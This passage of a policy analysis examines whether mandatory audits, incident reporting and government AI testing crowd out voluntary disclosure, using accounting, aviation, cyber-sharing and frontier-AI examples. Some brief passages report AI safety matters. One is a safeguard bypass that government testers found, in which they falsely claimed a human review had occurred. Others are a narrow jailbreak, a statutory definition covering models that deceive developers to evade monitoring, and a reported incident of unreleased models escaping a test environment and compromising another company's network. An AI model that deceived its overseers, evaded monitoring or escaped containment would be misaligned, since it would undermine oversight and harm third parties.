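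Volunteering for a test also signals less when few careful firms do it, because customers then have less reason to think badly of firms that refuse. In the example of the two developers, suppose only one careful developer in ten volunteers, perhaps because the others are too busy. Then 47 percent of the developers that stay out are careful, so customers pay them about $79,000, and volunteering brings in an extra $21,000 instead of $40,000.

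### How a compulsory check can support voluntary statements

A mandate can also make voluntary statements more credible. Suppose a company's managers forecast a profit of $10 million, and a year later the audited accounts show $6 million. Investors will trust the next forecast less. Without the audit, the managers could have made the final figure match the forecast. Managers who know an auditor will check the final figure therefore have a reason to forecast honestly, and investors have a reason to believe them. Accounting researchers call this the confirmation hypothesis.

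Ball, Jayaraman and Shivakumar (2012), in *Audited financial reporting and voluntary disclosure as complements*, used the fees that companies pay their auditors to measure how thoroughly auditors check the accounts. Companies that committed to higher fees issued more frequent, specific, timely and accurate forecasts, and investors found the forecasts more informative. This association could have other causes. For example, a well-run company might pay for a thorough audit and also keep its investors well informed.

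Another limitation is that the study compares more checking with less, and companies chose some of that checking themselves. It doesn't compare companies that must have an audit with companies that don't have to. The study is good evidence that outside checks and voluntary statements go together, but weaker evidence that a law requiring a minimum check would increase voluntary statements.

A forced change of auditor provides a test that depends less on companies' choices. When the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors. Frankel, Kalay and colleagues, in *Complementarity between Audited Financial Reporting and Voluntary Disclosure*, treat this as a shock to the quality of the clients' reporting, and find that the clients issued forecasts more often after switching. The confirmation hypothesis predicts this if the new auditors were stricter. But Andersen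 collapsed in a scandal over its audits of Enron, an energy company, so its former clients also had an unusual need to reassure investors.

Voluntary and compulsory disclosure can also replace each other. Minnis and Shroff (2017), in *Why Regulate Private Firm Disclosure and Auditing?*, describe a study by Baginski and Hinson (2016) in which some companies stopped issuing forecasts and others in the same industry started, apparently to make up for the lost information. If companies volunteer information when investors have too little, a law that gives investors more could lead some companies to volunteer less.

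Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the compulsory test covers the same thing as the voluntary statement. Suppose a developer publishes its own estimate of how often its model refuses dangerous requests. If the government measures and publishes that rate for every model, the developer's estimate adds nothing, and the developer may stop producing it. If the developer instead describes how it expects its next model to behave, a later government test can show whether it was right. Customers can then check the developer's record, and a developer with a good record has a reason to say more. This requires the government to publish enough detail for the comparison, which a bare pass would seldom provide.

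Research on auditor inspections supports the point about publication. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a US regulator, inspects some foreign audit firms and later publishes its reports. *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility* (Shroff, 2015) compares the clients of inspected auditors with other companies outside the United States, and treats inspection and publication as separate events. The clients borrowed and invested more after the reports came out, but not after the inspections alone. According to *Study*, MIT Sloan's summary of the research, long-term debt rose by 11.5 percent and capital spending by 10.9 percent, based on nearly 20,000 company-years in 22 countries. Neither the auditors nor their clients had volunteered for these inspections, so lenders seem to have responded to the published information without the signal that volunteering would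 send.

### Why a firm might want everyone to publish

Firms may dislike publishing their accounts alone but accept it if their competitors have to do the same. Minnis and Shroff surveyed more than 2,000 European companies, most of them small, about the rules on publishing accounts. The companies overwhelmingly said they would not publish if the law stopped requiring it, yet most supported a rule that makes everyone publish. One of their main worries was that competitors would see their figures, and many also read their competitors' figures. A common rule gives a company some information in return for what it reveals, which it would not get by publishing alone.

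The companies felt differently about audits, and most wanted the requirement to end. If it did, 58 percent said they would not have their accounts audited, mostly because of the fees and the time involved. Minnis and Shroff interpret this to mean that a company gets most of the benefit of its own audit, for example through cheaper loans, so those that would benefit can buy one themselves.

An AI developer might similarly oppose compulsory testing but support compulsory publication of the results, or the reverse. A developer has reason to pay for a test that reassures its customers even if no law requires it. A report on how testers got around its safeguards could help other developers fix similar weaknesses, but the developer that publishes it bears all the embarrassment and may also help attackers. Requiring such reports would crowd out very little voluntary publication, because few developers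 would have published them anyway.

### Standing out above the legal minimum

A law that requires everyone to take a basic test leaves developers free to take harder ones. The British audits show that work meeting the same legal requirement can vary widely in quality. Lennox and Pittman found that companies that later dropped the audit had been paying relatively low fees, which suggests that they had found auditors willing to do less thorough work. A company that bought a more thorough audit could still stand out if lenders could tell the difference.

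Listed companies in Canada must have their annual accounts audited, but they can decide whether to pay for a further review by an outside auditor. According to University of Edinburgh Business School's *Save Money to Lose Money?*, companies that went without the review had a cost of debt 0.3 percentage points higher. That difference, which would be $300,000 a year on $100 million of debt, was considerably more than the review would have cost. The companies that skipped the review may have been riskier anyway, but lenders could apparently still distinguish between companies that had all met the same legal requirement.

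In the example, suppose the compulsory test tells customers nothing, and a deeper voluntary test costs each developer as much as the compulsory one. A careful developer that takes both tests is left with $68,000. If it takes only the compulsory test, customers assume it is careless and it is left with $44,000, so it takes both. A careless developer still finds the deeper test too expensive. The careful developer has less than the $84,000 it had under the voluntary system, but it does twice as much testing. A mandate can therefore increase voluntary effort if careful developers must test further to distinguish themselves. A careful developer would take only the compulsory test if the deeper one cost it more than $40,000.

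A frontier developer could go further by giving testers more time or access than the law requires, or by publishing a fuller account of what they found. If a law required only a test of the finished product, a developer could also keep giving CAISI versions with reduced safeguards and tell its customers that it does.

### Who would pay for the distinction

This assumes that somebody rewards a developer for choosing outside tests. The evidence that this choice has commercial value comes from lenders to ordinary companies, and none of it shows that AI customers, insurers or investors now reward developers for volunteering. The effect may also be weaker for AI developers. A lender loses its own money if a borrower fails, so it cares about the risk that the auditor checks. CAISI's tests concern national security, and if a model helped someone carry out an attack, much of the harm would fall on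 people who never bought it. A business that wants help with its software may not pay extra to reduce that risk, although a government customer might.

Frontier developers are also few and well known. Large customers can try their models, and investors can ask to see internal test results. Kausar and colleagues found smaller effects for companies that had other ways to reassure lenders, and the leading developers are probably in that position. A little-known developer would gain more from a public body's test, just as an obscure borrower gains more from an audit.

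If every leading developer already has a testing agreement, having one doesn't set any of them apart, so a mandate would take away little of *S*. Only a refusal would stand out, and officials would probably notice it before customers did. Insurance premiums could provide evidence that the distinction has value. An insurer that covers a developer's liability for harm to third parties has to pay if the developer turns out to be careless, so a lower premium for developers that volunteer for deeper tests would show that the insurer believes the signal.

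## Information sharing when some reporting becomes compulsory

The remaining benefit in the inequality for joining is *I*, the information a firm gets from taking part. Some of it comes from the government, such as the watchlist checks that chemical companies lost in 2023, but much of it comes from other firms. A firm can learn from its competitors' mistakes only if those competitors are willing to describe them.

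Firms have several reasons to share information without being asked. A bank that tells other banks how an intruder got into its systems can hope for a warning from them next time. A company in trouble may get help from an agency or a competitor that has seen the same problem before. Some sharing also comes from goodwill, often between engineers who have known each other for years. But a customer could use what the company says in a lawsuit, a regulator could use it to impose a fine, and a journalist could get hold of it. Competitors also worry about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between them, because a conversation about a dangerous product can easily turn into one about when to release it.

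### Assurance and caution

Suppose ten developers each have one near miss a year. A warning about it is worth $20,000 to each of the other nine, and costs the sender $60,000 in legal review and risk of bad publicity. If all ten send warnings, each spends $60,000 and receives warnings worth $180,000. A developer that kept quiet would receive the same warnings free, so assume that developers share only with those that share back. Sharing then pays only if at least four others share. If every developer expects only two others to share, nobody does, although they would all gain if everybody did.

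A legal duty to report can solve this problem. If all ten developers have to report near misses to an agency, and the agency passes the warnings on, none has to guess what the others will do. Each ends up $120,000 a year better off than when nobody shared.

The duty to report can also make each warning less useful. An engineer who used to ring a counterpart at another company could explain what went wrong and answer questions. Once the company has to file a report, its lawyers get involved. They know that officials may compare the report with the company's other statements and that an extra detail can reveal an earlier mistake, so the safest advice is to report only what the law requires. If the technical explanation made up $15,000 of each warning's value and every company now leaves it out, each developer receives warnings worth $45,000 but still spends $60,000 on its own warnings, so it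 would be better off if nobody shared.

Companies may not all react this way. A company that has investigated an incident and written it up for the government can tell its competitors about it with little extra work. How cautious its lawyers are probably depends on what officials can do with the information, a question aviation regulators have dealt with for fifty years.

### Accidents and near misses in aviation

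US rules require an aircraft's operator to notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately after an accident, and after certain serious incidents such as a fire in flight. They don't cover most near misses, which can be just as informative. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood a clearance to approach the airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines flight had narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

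NASA traces the origin of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to this crash. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have been able to send it confidential reports of anything that worried them since April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, pays for the system but does not run it. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that people would not trust a programme run by the agency that punishes them, so it asked NASA to be a neutral third party.

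NASA removes the names from the reports before it adds them to its database. According to the FAA's *AC 00-46D*, a federal regulation bars the FAA from using a report, or anything derived from it, in disciplinary action, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA can still act if it learns of a violation another way. But it normally waives the penalty if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days and had not broken the rules in the previous five years.

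This waiver gives pilots a self-interested reason to report, and it has value only because the FAA enforces compulsory rules. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude could have their licence suspended, and reporting to NASA is an easy way to guard against that. The EPA's Audit Policy gives companies a similar incentive.

Airlines and repair companies can also set up an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) for their employees. These programmes are meant to collect information that might reveal the precursors of accidents, according to FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020). Each rests on an agreement between the FAA, the company and usually a union. Under an earlier edition of the guidance, FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)* (2002), the parties agree to resolve safety problems by correcting them rather than by punishing the employee. FAA's *AC 120-66A* (2000) excludes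 apparent crimes, drug and alcohol abuse, and intentional falsification.

| | Who reports | Who receives the report | Protection from FAA penalties | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident notification (compulsory) | The aircraft's operator | National Transportation Safety Board | None | |
| ASRS (voluntary) | Individuals | NASA | No use of the report, and usually no penalty for an inadvertent violation | Crimes and accidents |
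| ASAP (voluntary) | Employees of a participating company | The company, the FAA and usually a union | Correction instead of punishment | Crimes, drugs, alcohol and falsification |

The exclusions mostly keep the events of greatest legal concern out of the voluntary systems. A pilot can't use a report to NASA to escape the consequences of an accident, but has little to fear from describing a near miss in full. Lawyers therefore have less reason to restrict voluntary reports for the sake of the compulsory ones.

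Voluntary reporting has grown under these arrangements. ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives an average of 8,841 a month for 2023 and a total of more than two million since the program began. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) gives an average of about 11,000 a month for the first part of 2025. Some of this growth may not reflect greater willingness to report. NASA receives reports electronically from companies that already collect them, so an employee's report to an airline can also add to the ASRS total.

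A change in the number of reports can be hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs an ASAP for charter operators and similar companies, and received 1,072 reports from 292 members in the first half of 2025. The monthly number fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation suggests that winter weather and holiday traffic had raised the January figure and that safety had improved, but it also says members may have become less willing to report. Its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counts 2,079 reports for the whole year and says the foundation will watch for "Reporting Fatigue". If a new reporting law had taken effect that spring, critics could easily have blamed it for the 30 percent fall.

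Aviation shows that compulsory and voluntary reporting can coexist for decades. But the duty to report accidents is older than ASRS, so aviation does not show how introducing compulsory reporting affects an existing voluntary system. Voluntary reporting in aviation also depends on a reward that would be difficult to copy for AI. The FAA can suspend the licences of pilots and mechanics, so it can reward them for reporting by promising not to. AI engineers have no such licences. A regulator could promise leniency to the company instead, but then the company and its lawyers would decide whether to report, rather than the person who noticed the problem.

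### The 2015 cyber-sharing law

In cyber security, the US government first tried to encourage sharing by removing legal risks. Sharing is voluntary under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share signs of a cyber threat, such as the address an attack came from, with the government or each other. The protection covers liability, including under antitrust law, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

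The law also led to Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that CISA runs to pass technical warnings between computers in real time. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concludes that the law has helped sharing, and says that organisations outside the federal government previously had no readily available way to share information. But the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) shows that participation in AIS has fallen substantially since 2020.

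| | Non-federal participants | All participants | Warnings shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 155 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2020 | 252 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 129 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 117 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 71 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 87 | 105 | 10.3 |

The number of non-federal participants in AIS fell by a third between 2021 and 2024. The Inspector General blames inadequate recruitment by CISA, which seems a more likely explanation than the compulsory reporting law that Congress passed in March 2022. About three quarters of the fall since 2020 came in 2021, before the law passed. The duty to report has still not taken effect, and it covers a company's own incidents, whereas AIS mostly carries technical clues about attackers. Legal protection remained in place throughout the decline, so it was evidently not enough to keep organisations in the system.

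The number of warnings is an even worse measure of cooperation. It fell by over 90 percent in 2022 because one federal participant that had been sharing about 9 million warnings stopped. It recovered in 2024 mainly because one cybersecurity company joined, supplying 89 percent of the warnings in the collection open to all participants and 83 percent of those in the federal one. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been below 2.3 million.

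AIS may still be useful to those who remain. The Inspector General's office asked 135 participants, and the ten who answered said it was. The service costs about $1 million a month to run, which came to more than $110,000 per participant in 2024.

The law expired on 30 September 2025 and, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again in early 2026. If companies share mainly because the law protects them, sharing should have fallen. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange cyber threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share or existing ones from sharing more.

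The container scanning law may likewise have deterred newcomers more than existing members. But Daniel represents security companies, which might keep sharing when a hospital or water company would stop. The lapses were also brief, and companies may have expected Congress to renew the law. One of the renewal bills would have restored the protection retroactively.

Industry groups are much more pessimistic. They told Congress in July that Gold Eagle, a new Treasury Department clearinghouse that brings companies and agencies together to find and fix software weaknesses, depends on the law's protections. These groups want the law renewed, so they have a reason to emphasise the danger.

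As of early December 2026, the law is due to expire on the 11th. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend it through 2035. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that senators were still negotiating on 3 December over a package that might include the defence bill. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants the law to restrict the government's contacts with social media companies. He will presumably lose the chair when Democrats take over the Senate in January.

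### Compulsory cyber reports

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) because it no longer thought voluntary reports were enough. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the change to two attacks. In the SolarWinds case, intruders hid malicious code in an update to software that many government agencies used. The public found out in December 2020 largely because FireEye, a security company and one of the victims, chose to disclose what it had found. Voluntary disclosure worked in that case, but other victims could have kept quiet. A few months later, Colonial Pipeline shut down a major fuel pipeline after an attack.

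Under the proposed rule, companies would have to tell CISA about a substantial incident within 72 hours and about a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. It was still there on 11 November, as MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports, so most private companies still report to CISA voluntarily. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

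The 72 hours would run from when a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, which could limit what its staff tell others. Suppose an engineer writes to a friend at another company on Monday, saying that somebody seems to have broken in. The company's lawyers decide on Thursday that the incident counts, and the company reports it on Saturday. Officials who see the message could argue that the 72 hours began on Monday and that the report was two days late. The lawyers may then tell engineers not to discuss suspected incidents with outsiders until the company has filed its report, even though a warning is most useful in the first few days.

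CIRCIA reduces this risk somewhat. It bars agencies from basing enforcement action on information they have only because a company reported it to CISA, and gives similar protection to voluntary reports. But companies that warn each other still depend on the 2015 law for protection. If that law expires and CIRCIA takes effect, a company will have clearer protection when it tells the government about an attack than when it tells a competitor. Sharing between companies might then fall, and it would be hard to tell which change caused it.

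CISA also has to be able to use the reports. Critics of the proposal said it would flood the agency with reports of minor incidents and collect sensitive information from victims, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). If each covered organisation had one reportable incident every ten years (an invented rate), CISA would receive about 31,600 reports a year, or more than 120 each working day. A company that reports and never hears back gets none of the information that could make compulsory reporting worthwhile.

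*The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2016) considers whether a law requiring companies to report security breaches can work. In its model, companies have little reason to report breaches on their own, so the authority audits them and punishes those that failed to report. However, an auditor who finds an unreported breach can't tell whether the company hid it or never noticed it.

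This makes it hard to choose a penalty. Suppose companies notice 60 of every 100 breaches, reporting one costs $50,000 in legal fees and lost business, and auditors find a tenth of the breaches that go unreported. The fine has to be at least $500,000, or companies will do better by hiding breaches. But even if they all report honestly, auditors will find 4 of the 40 breaches that nobody noticed and impose $2 million in fines on companies that hid nothing. A smaller fine would be fairer to those companies, but it would make hiding a breach cheaper than reporting it. Laube and Böhme conclude that it may be difficult to find a penalty that leaves society better off, even on optimistic assumptions about how much the reports help reduce losses.

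Their earlier paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015), finds that a reporting duty can change how companies divide their spending between detecting breaches and preventing them. This matters for AI because a developer can reduce the number of incidents it has to report by monitoring its models less closely. But neither paper's model is very useful for studying crowding out. If companies have little reason to report voluntarily, as the 2016 paper assumes, there is little voluntary reporting for a mandate to crowd out.

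### What AI developers tell each other

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit organisation of frontier developers, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. Its members that year were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that very few details of how the arrangement works are public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether members exchange serious warnings every week or have hardly used the agreement.

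Each member of the group hears from only five others, so members can easily notice when one isn't sharing information, and they can exclude a company that receives information without sharing its own. But a warning about a weakness that affects every developer may not reach companies outside the group, such as xAI, the developer of Grok, which was not a member in 2025.

Felstead argues that fear of antitrust action may also keep developers from cooperating. The fear can have this effect even if it is not well founded. Until 2024, US antitrust agencies had joint guidelines that recognised the benefits of some cooperation between competitors. That year, Anthropic asked regulators to clarify what kinds of safety coordination the law allows.

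The risk varies a good deal with what developers share. If one tells another that a certain prompt gets around its safeguards, competition between them hardly suffers. Felstead also considers agreements to pause development when a model reaches some dangerous capability, and developers who make one are agreeing to limit what they sell. A company's lawyers might discourage both kinds of cooperation if they can't be sure what the developers will end up discussing.

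The 2015 cyber law already provides some protection. Daniel told Roll Call that its definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but would benefit from an update to address problems such as distillation attacks, in which somebody uses a model's answers to train a copy. However, the law is about threats to computer systems, so it is much less clear that it would protect a developer that tells competitors its model has learned to deceive testers.

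A duty to report to the government avoids most of the antitrust problem, because a developer that obeys it makes no agreement with competitors. The duty can also apply to developers that never joined the Forum. Felstead mentions a similar advantage of the EU's AI Act, whose reporting and testing requirements raise the minimum standard for all providers of the most capable models at once.

### Incident duties in California and New York

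Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

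California's definition is narrow. It covers the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a loss of control over a model, but only if this kills or injures somebody. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Near misses mostly fall outside the definition, as they do in aviation, so there is still much that developers can share voluntarily. The law also encourages, but doesn't require, developers to report incidents involving less capable models.

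The reporting duty gives developers only weak assurance that their competitors are sharing information too. Developers know that the others must report the same kinds of incident, but the reports are confidential. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year. A developer that wants to know quickly how an attacker got around a competitor's safeguards will still have to ask the competitor.

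An incident in 2026 gives some idea of how well voluntary disclosure works. OpenAI learned in August of access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government on 10 September. That it told the government at all is a point in favour of voluntary disclosure, but the delay was at least ten days and could have been almost six weeks. Even the shortest possible delay would have missed a 72-hour deadline, and the longest would also have missed California's 15-day deadline.

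The state laws would not necessarily have fixed this. Access to a portal would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California unless it also involved serious harm or deception of the developer. Even if it did, OpenAI would have had to tell officials in California, and Australia would have learned of it only if they or OpenAI passed the news on. A single case also can't show how often developers stay silent, because the incidents they never mention don't become known.

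No public data yet seem to show whether voluntary sharing has fallen or risen since California's duty began. The Forum does not appear to publish the number of warnings its members exchange, so there is no baseline, and New York's duty has not started. California's annual summaries will mainly count compulsory reports. The Forum could publish how many warnings its members have exchanged each quarter since March 2025 and how long they took to send them. Longer delays after January 2026 would be a reason to suspect that lawyers had started reviewing warnings before they were sent, even if the number of warnings had stayed the same.

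## Government testing of AI models and what a mandate would change

Frontier developers share information with governments mostly by letting officials test their models. In the United States they do this under agreements with CAISI, and no federal law requires it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first. On 5 May 2026 NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said CAISI had renegotiated its earlier ones. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), every major US frontier developer now takes part, although Meta was not among these five developers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests models using access that developers choose to grant.

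### What developers hand over and what they get back

The version of a model that customers use refuses many dangerous requests. If it doesn't help a tester break into a computer network, the tester can't easily tell whether the model lacks the ability or its safeguards are blocking it. This is why CAISI values versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Suppose the public version completes 2 of 100 hacking tasks and a version without safeguards completes 60. The safeguards held up well against these testers, but someone who got around them could do far more damage than the public version's score suggests. As long as a developer keeps its model's weights private, nobody else can easily produce a version without safeguards.

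The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities, assessments after release and joint research. Staff from other agencies can take part in the tests, and they give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. The figure of more than 40 evaluations is a running total up to May 2026. Some covered unreleased models, but NIST didn't say how many.

In return, developers learn about weaknesses in their models. SecureWorld reports that CAISI's work with Anthropic uncovered ways to bypass the company's safety mechanisms, such as falsely claiming that a human review had taken place, and that Anthropic then fixed the flaws. Developers also get one main government contact for testing and some influence over what officials consider safe. Ronald Lewis of Black Duck, a software security company, told SecureWorld that taking part signals responsibility and increases demand for security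 products.

A developer can't be sure how long its relationship with CAISI will last. CAISI had no permanent legal standing when the May agreements were announced, and one of its directors, Collin Burns, had lost the job after four days because White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. The chemical companies that lost their contacts at CISA said this eroded their trust, and AI developers could lose trust in CAISI the same way even if no new law is passed.

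### The June 2026 order and the framework that followed

In June President Trump signed an order that set up a second voluntary arrangement, this time limited to models with advanced cyber capabilities. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires agencies to develop classified tests of these capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Developers can also help choose those partners.

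The length of this period was disputed. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. Industry representatives argued that a longer review would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Some administration officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that both the May draft and the final order ruled out licensing.

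The White House completed the framework in August and discussed it with developers but decided not to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). It announced no agreements after the meeting (Campus Technology, 2026, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*) and had not confirmed whether any developer would submit models (CADE, *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models*). Without knowing which developers joined, outsiders can't tell whether a later law causes any to leave.

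### Compulsion without a testing law

Voluntary testing takes place alongside other powers the government can use against a developer. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The department allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again after two weeks and lifted all restrictions on 30 June. OpenAI limited public access to its new GPT-5.6 model on 26 June, after talks with the administration.

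This account comes from a letter by five Democratic senators, published by Sen. Mark Warner's office in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The senators accept that the administration may have had real security concerns, but they object that it acted case by case, under standards that outsiders could not see. They want Congress to pass a public framework.

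Anthropic's existing agreement with CAISI did not protect it from the suspension. The concern behind the suspension was later described as a narrow jailbreak, a way to get a model to ignore some of its safeguards. The letter does not say who found it. If government testers had found it using access Anthropic gave them, other developers would have a reason to give testers less access. This risk to voluntary cooperation exists even without a testing mandate, and a law limiting officials' power to suspend models could reduce it.

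### What the proposed laws would compel

The bill closest to the voluntary arrangements is the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, suggests that it may contain the central proposal in a wider package from Warner. The bill would require developers to give NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market, but NSA could not stop the release. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November, is stricter. According to MeriTalk, developers could generally release a model only after implementing NSA's recommendations, unless NSA missed its deadline.

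According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft bill would instead have developers test their own models, and outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the models and the developers. The department could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

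| | Who tests | When | What developers must provide | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | CAISI and other agencies | Before and after release | Nothing by law | The developer |
| June 2026 order | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Nothing by law | The developer |
| Secure AI Development Act | NSA | At least 21 days before release | The model, including its weights and the software needed to run it | The developer |
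| American AI Security Act | NSA | Before release or after a substantial modification, for 30 days plus a possible 30 | Access to the model, and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans | The developer, but generally only after it implements NSA's recommendations |
| Anthropic's draft | The developer and registered evaluators | Regularly | Safety plans, public reports and incident reports | The developer, unless a judge halts the model |

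Warner's compulsory period is shorter than the voluntary one, and it may also start later. Suppose a developer now gives the government a model 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, who then use it for two weeks before the public gets it. Officials have the model for 44 days before its public release. A developer that did only what Warner's bill required could cut that time by 9 days if release to partners counts as putting the model on the market, or by 23 days if it doesn't. Either reduction would be crowding out in the strict sense, although a developer that now gives officials no access would have to give them at least 21 days.

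Warner's bill sets a minimum fine of $100,000 for each day a model is on the market in breach of the duty, which is low for companies of this size. A developer that earns $500 million a year from AI, one of the thresholds in Anthropic's framework, takes in about $1.4 million a day. The Attorney General would first have to warn the developer and give it seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over to the NSA. A court could impose a larger fine, and withdrawing a popular model would be costly, but a developer might still risk releasing a model without the review. An earlier U.S. Senate bill, S.2938 of 2025, set the minimum fine at $1 million a day.

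### What would still depend on goodwill

A legal duty to give "access" could cover only the version that customers will use. The American AI Security Act would leave the details to the Commerce Department's regulations, which could require access to a version without safeguards. Warner's bill deals with the problem more directly by giving testers the model's weights, which would let them retrain it to stop refusing requests. They might do this less well than the developer, and it would take up some of their 21 days. Still, a law that compels developers to hand over the weights would replace much of what CAISI now gets through goodwill, so the effect would be more substitution than crowding out.

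Testers also benefit from the developer's help. An engineer can tell them which attacks nearly worked in the company's own tests, or explain that the model behaves differently when it has more time to think. The American AI Security Act would make developers provide information about their safety tests, but a company could comply by handing over a thousand pages of results without pointing out the important ones. Officials would find it hard to prove that the company had been unhelpful.

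Both NSA bills would tie required tests to a coming release, so developers could keep a model for internal use without showing it to anyone. Internal models can also cause harm. The senators' letter says that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment in July and compromised another company's network. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach, at the AI platform Hugging Face, began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. A duty to submit models before release would not by itself have brought that model to NSA before the breach. CAISI can test models that developers have no immediate plans to release, but only if the developers agree. If a mandate led developers to treat release as the point when testing starts, officials could lose the chance to examine some models when they most need to.

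Warner's bill would require NSA to share guidance based on the tests, but it describes the developer's response as voluntary, so developers would also remain free to ignore what NSA finds. This freedom could make developers more open during testing, because they have less to lose when they control what happens afterward.

### Inspection relief and the cost of delay

Inspection relief (*R*), one of the benefits in the inequality for joining, is close to zero for AI developers because no federal inspector tests every AI model before release. A mandate therefore can't take relief away from developers the way universal scanning could take it away from importers. The main result from the customs model doesn't carry over to AI, at least while testing remains voluntary.

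A mandate could encourage voluntary cooperation if officials treated cooperative developers more lightly, or discourage it if officials used what developers told them as a reason for delay. Suppose the possible 30-day extension in the American AI Security Act would cost a developer $20 million in lost sales. If developers that share early versions of their models face a 10 percent chance of an extension and others face a 40 percent chance, sharing saves a developer an expected $6 million.

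Suppose a developer suspects a weakness in its model. Telling NSA's testers would save the developer $2 million in research, because they would help investigate, but it would raise the chance of an extension from 10 to 40 percent. The expected cost of that increase is again $6 million, so the developer does better to keep quiet. Under a voluntary agreement, it would tell the testers because it would still decide when to release. It would also tell them under the mandate if a 30-day delay cost it less than about $6.7 million, so developers have the most reason to keep quiet about the models that earn the most.

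A fixed review period could also lead developers to involve testers later. Under a voluntary agreement, a developer can show officials a rough version and keep changing it. If substantially changing a model after a formal review meant repeating the review, the developer would have a reason to wait until the model was nearly finished, when serious problems are harder to fix. A developer could still share rough versions informally before the formal review, but it would have to trust officials not to use what they learned to prolong that review.

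### Whether developers joined to avoid a law

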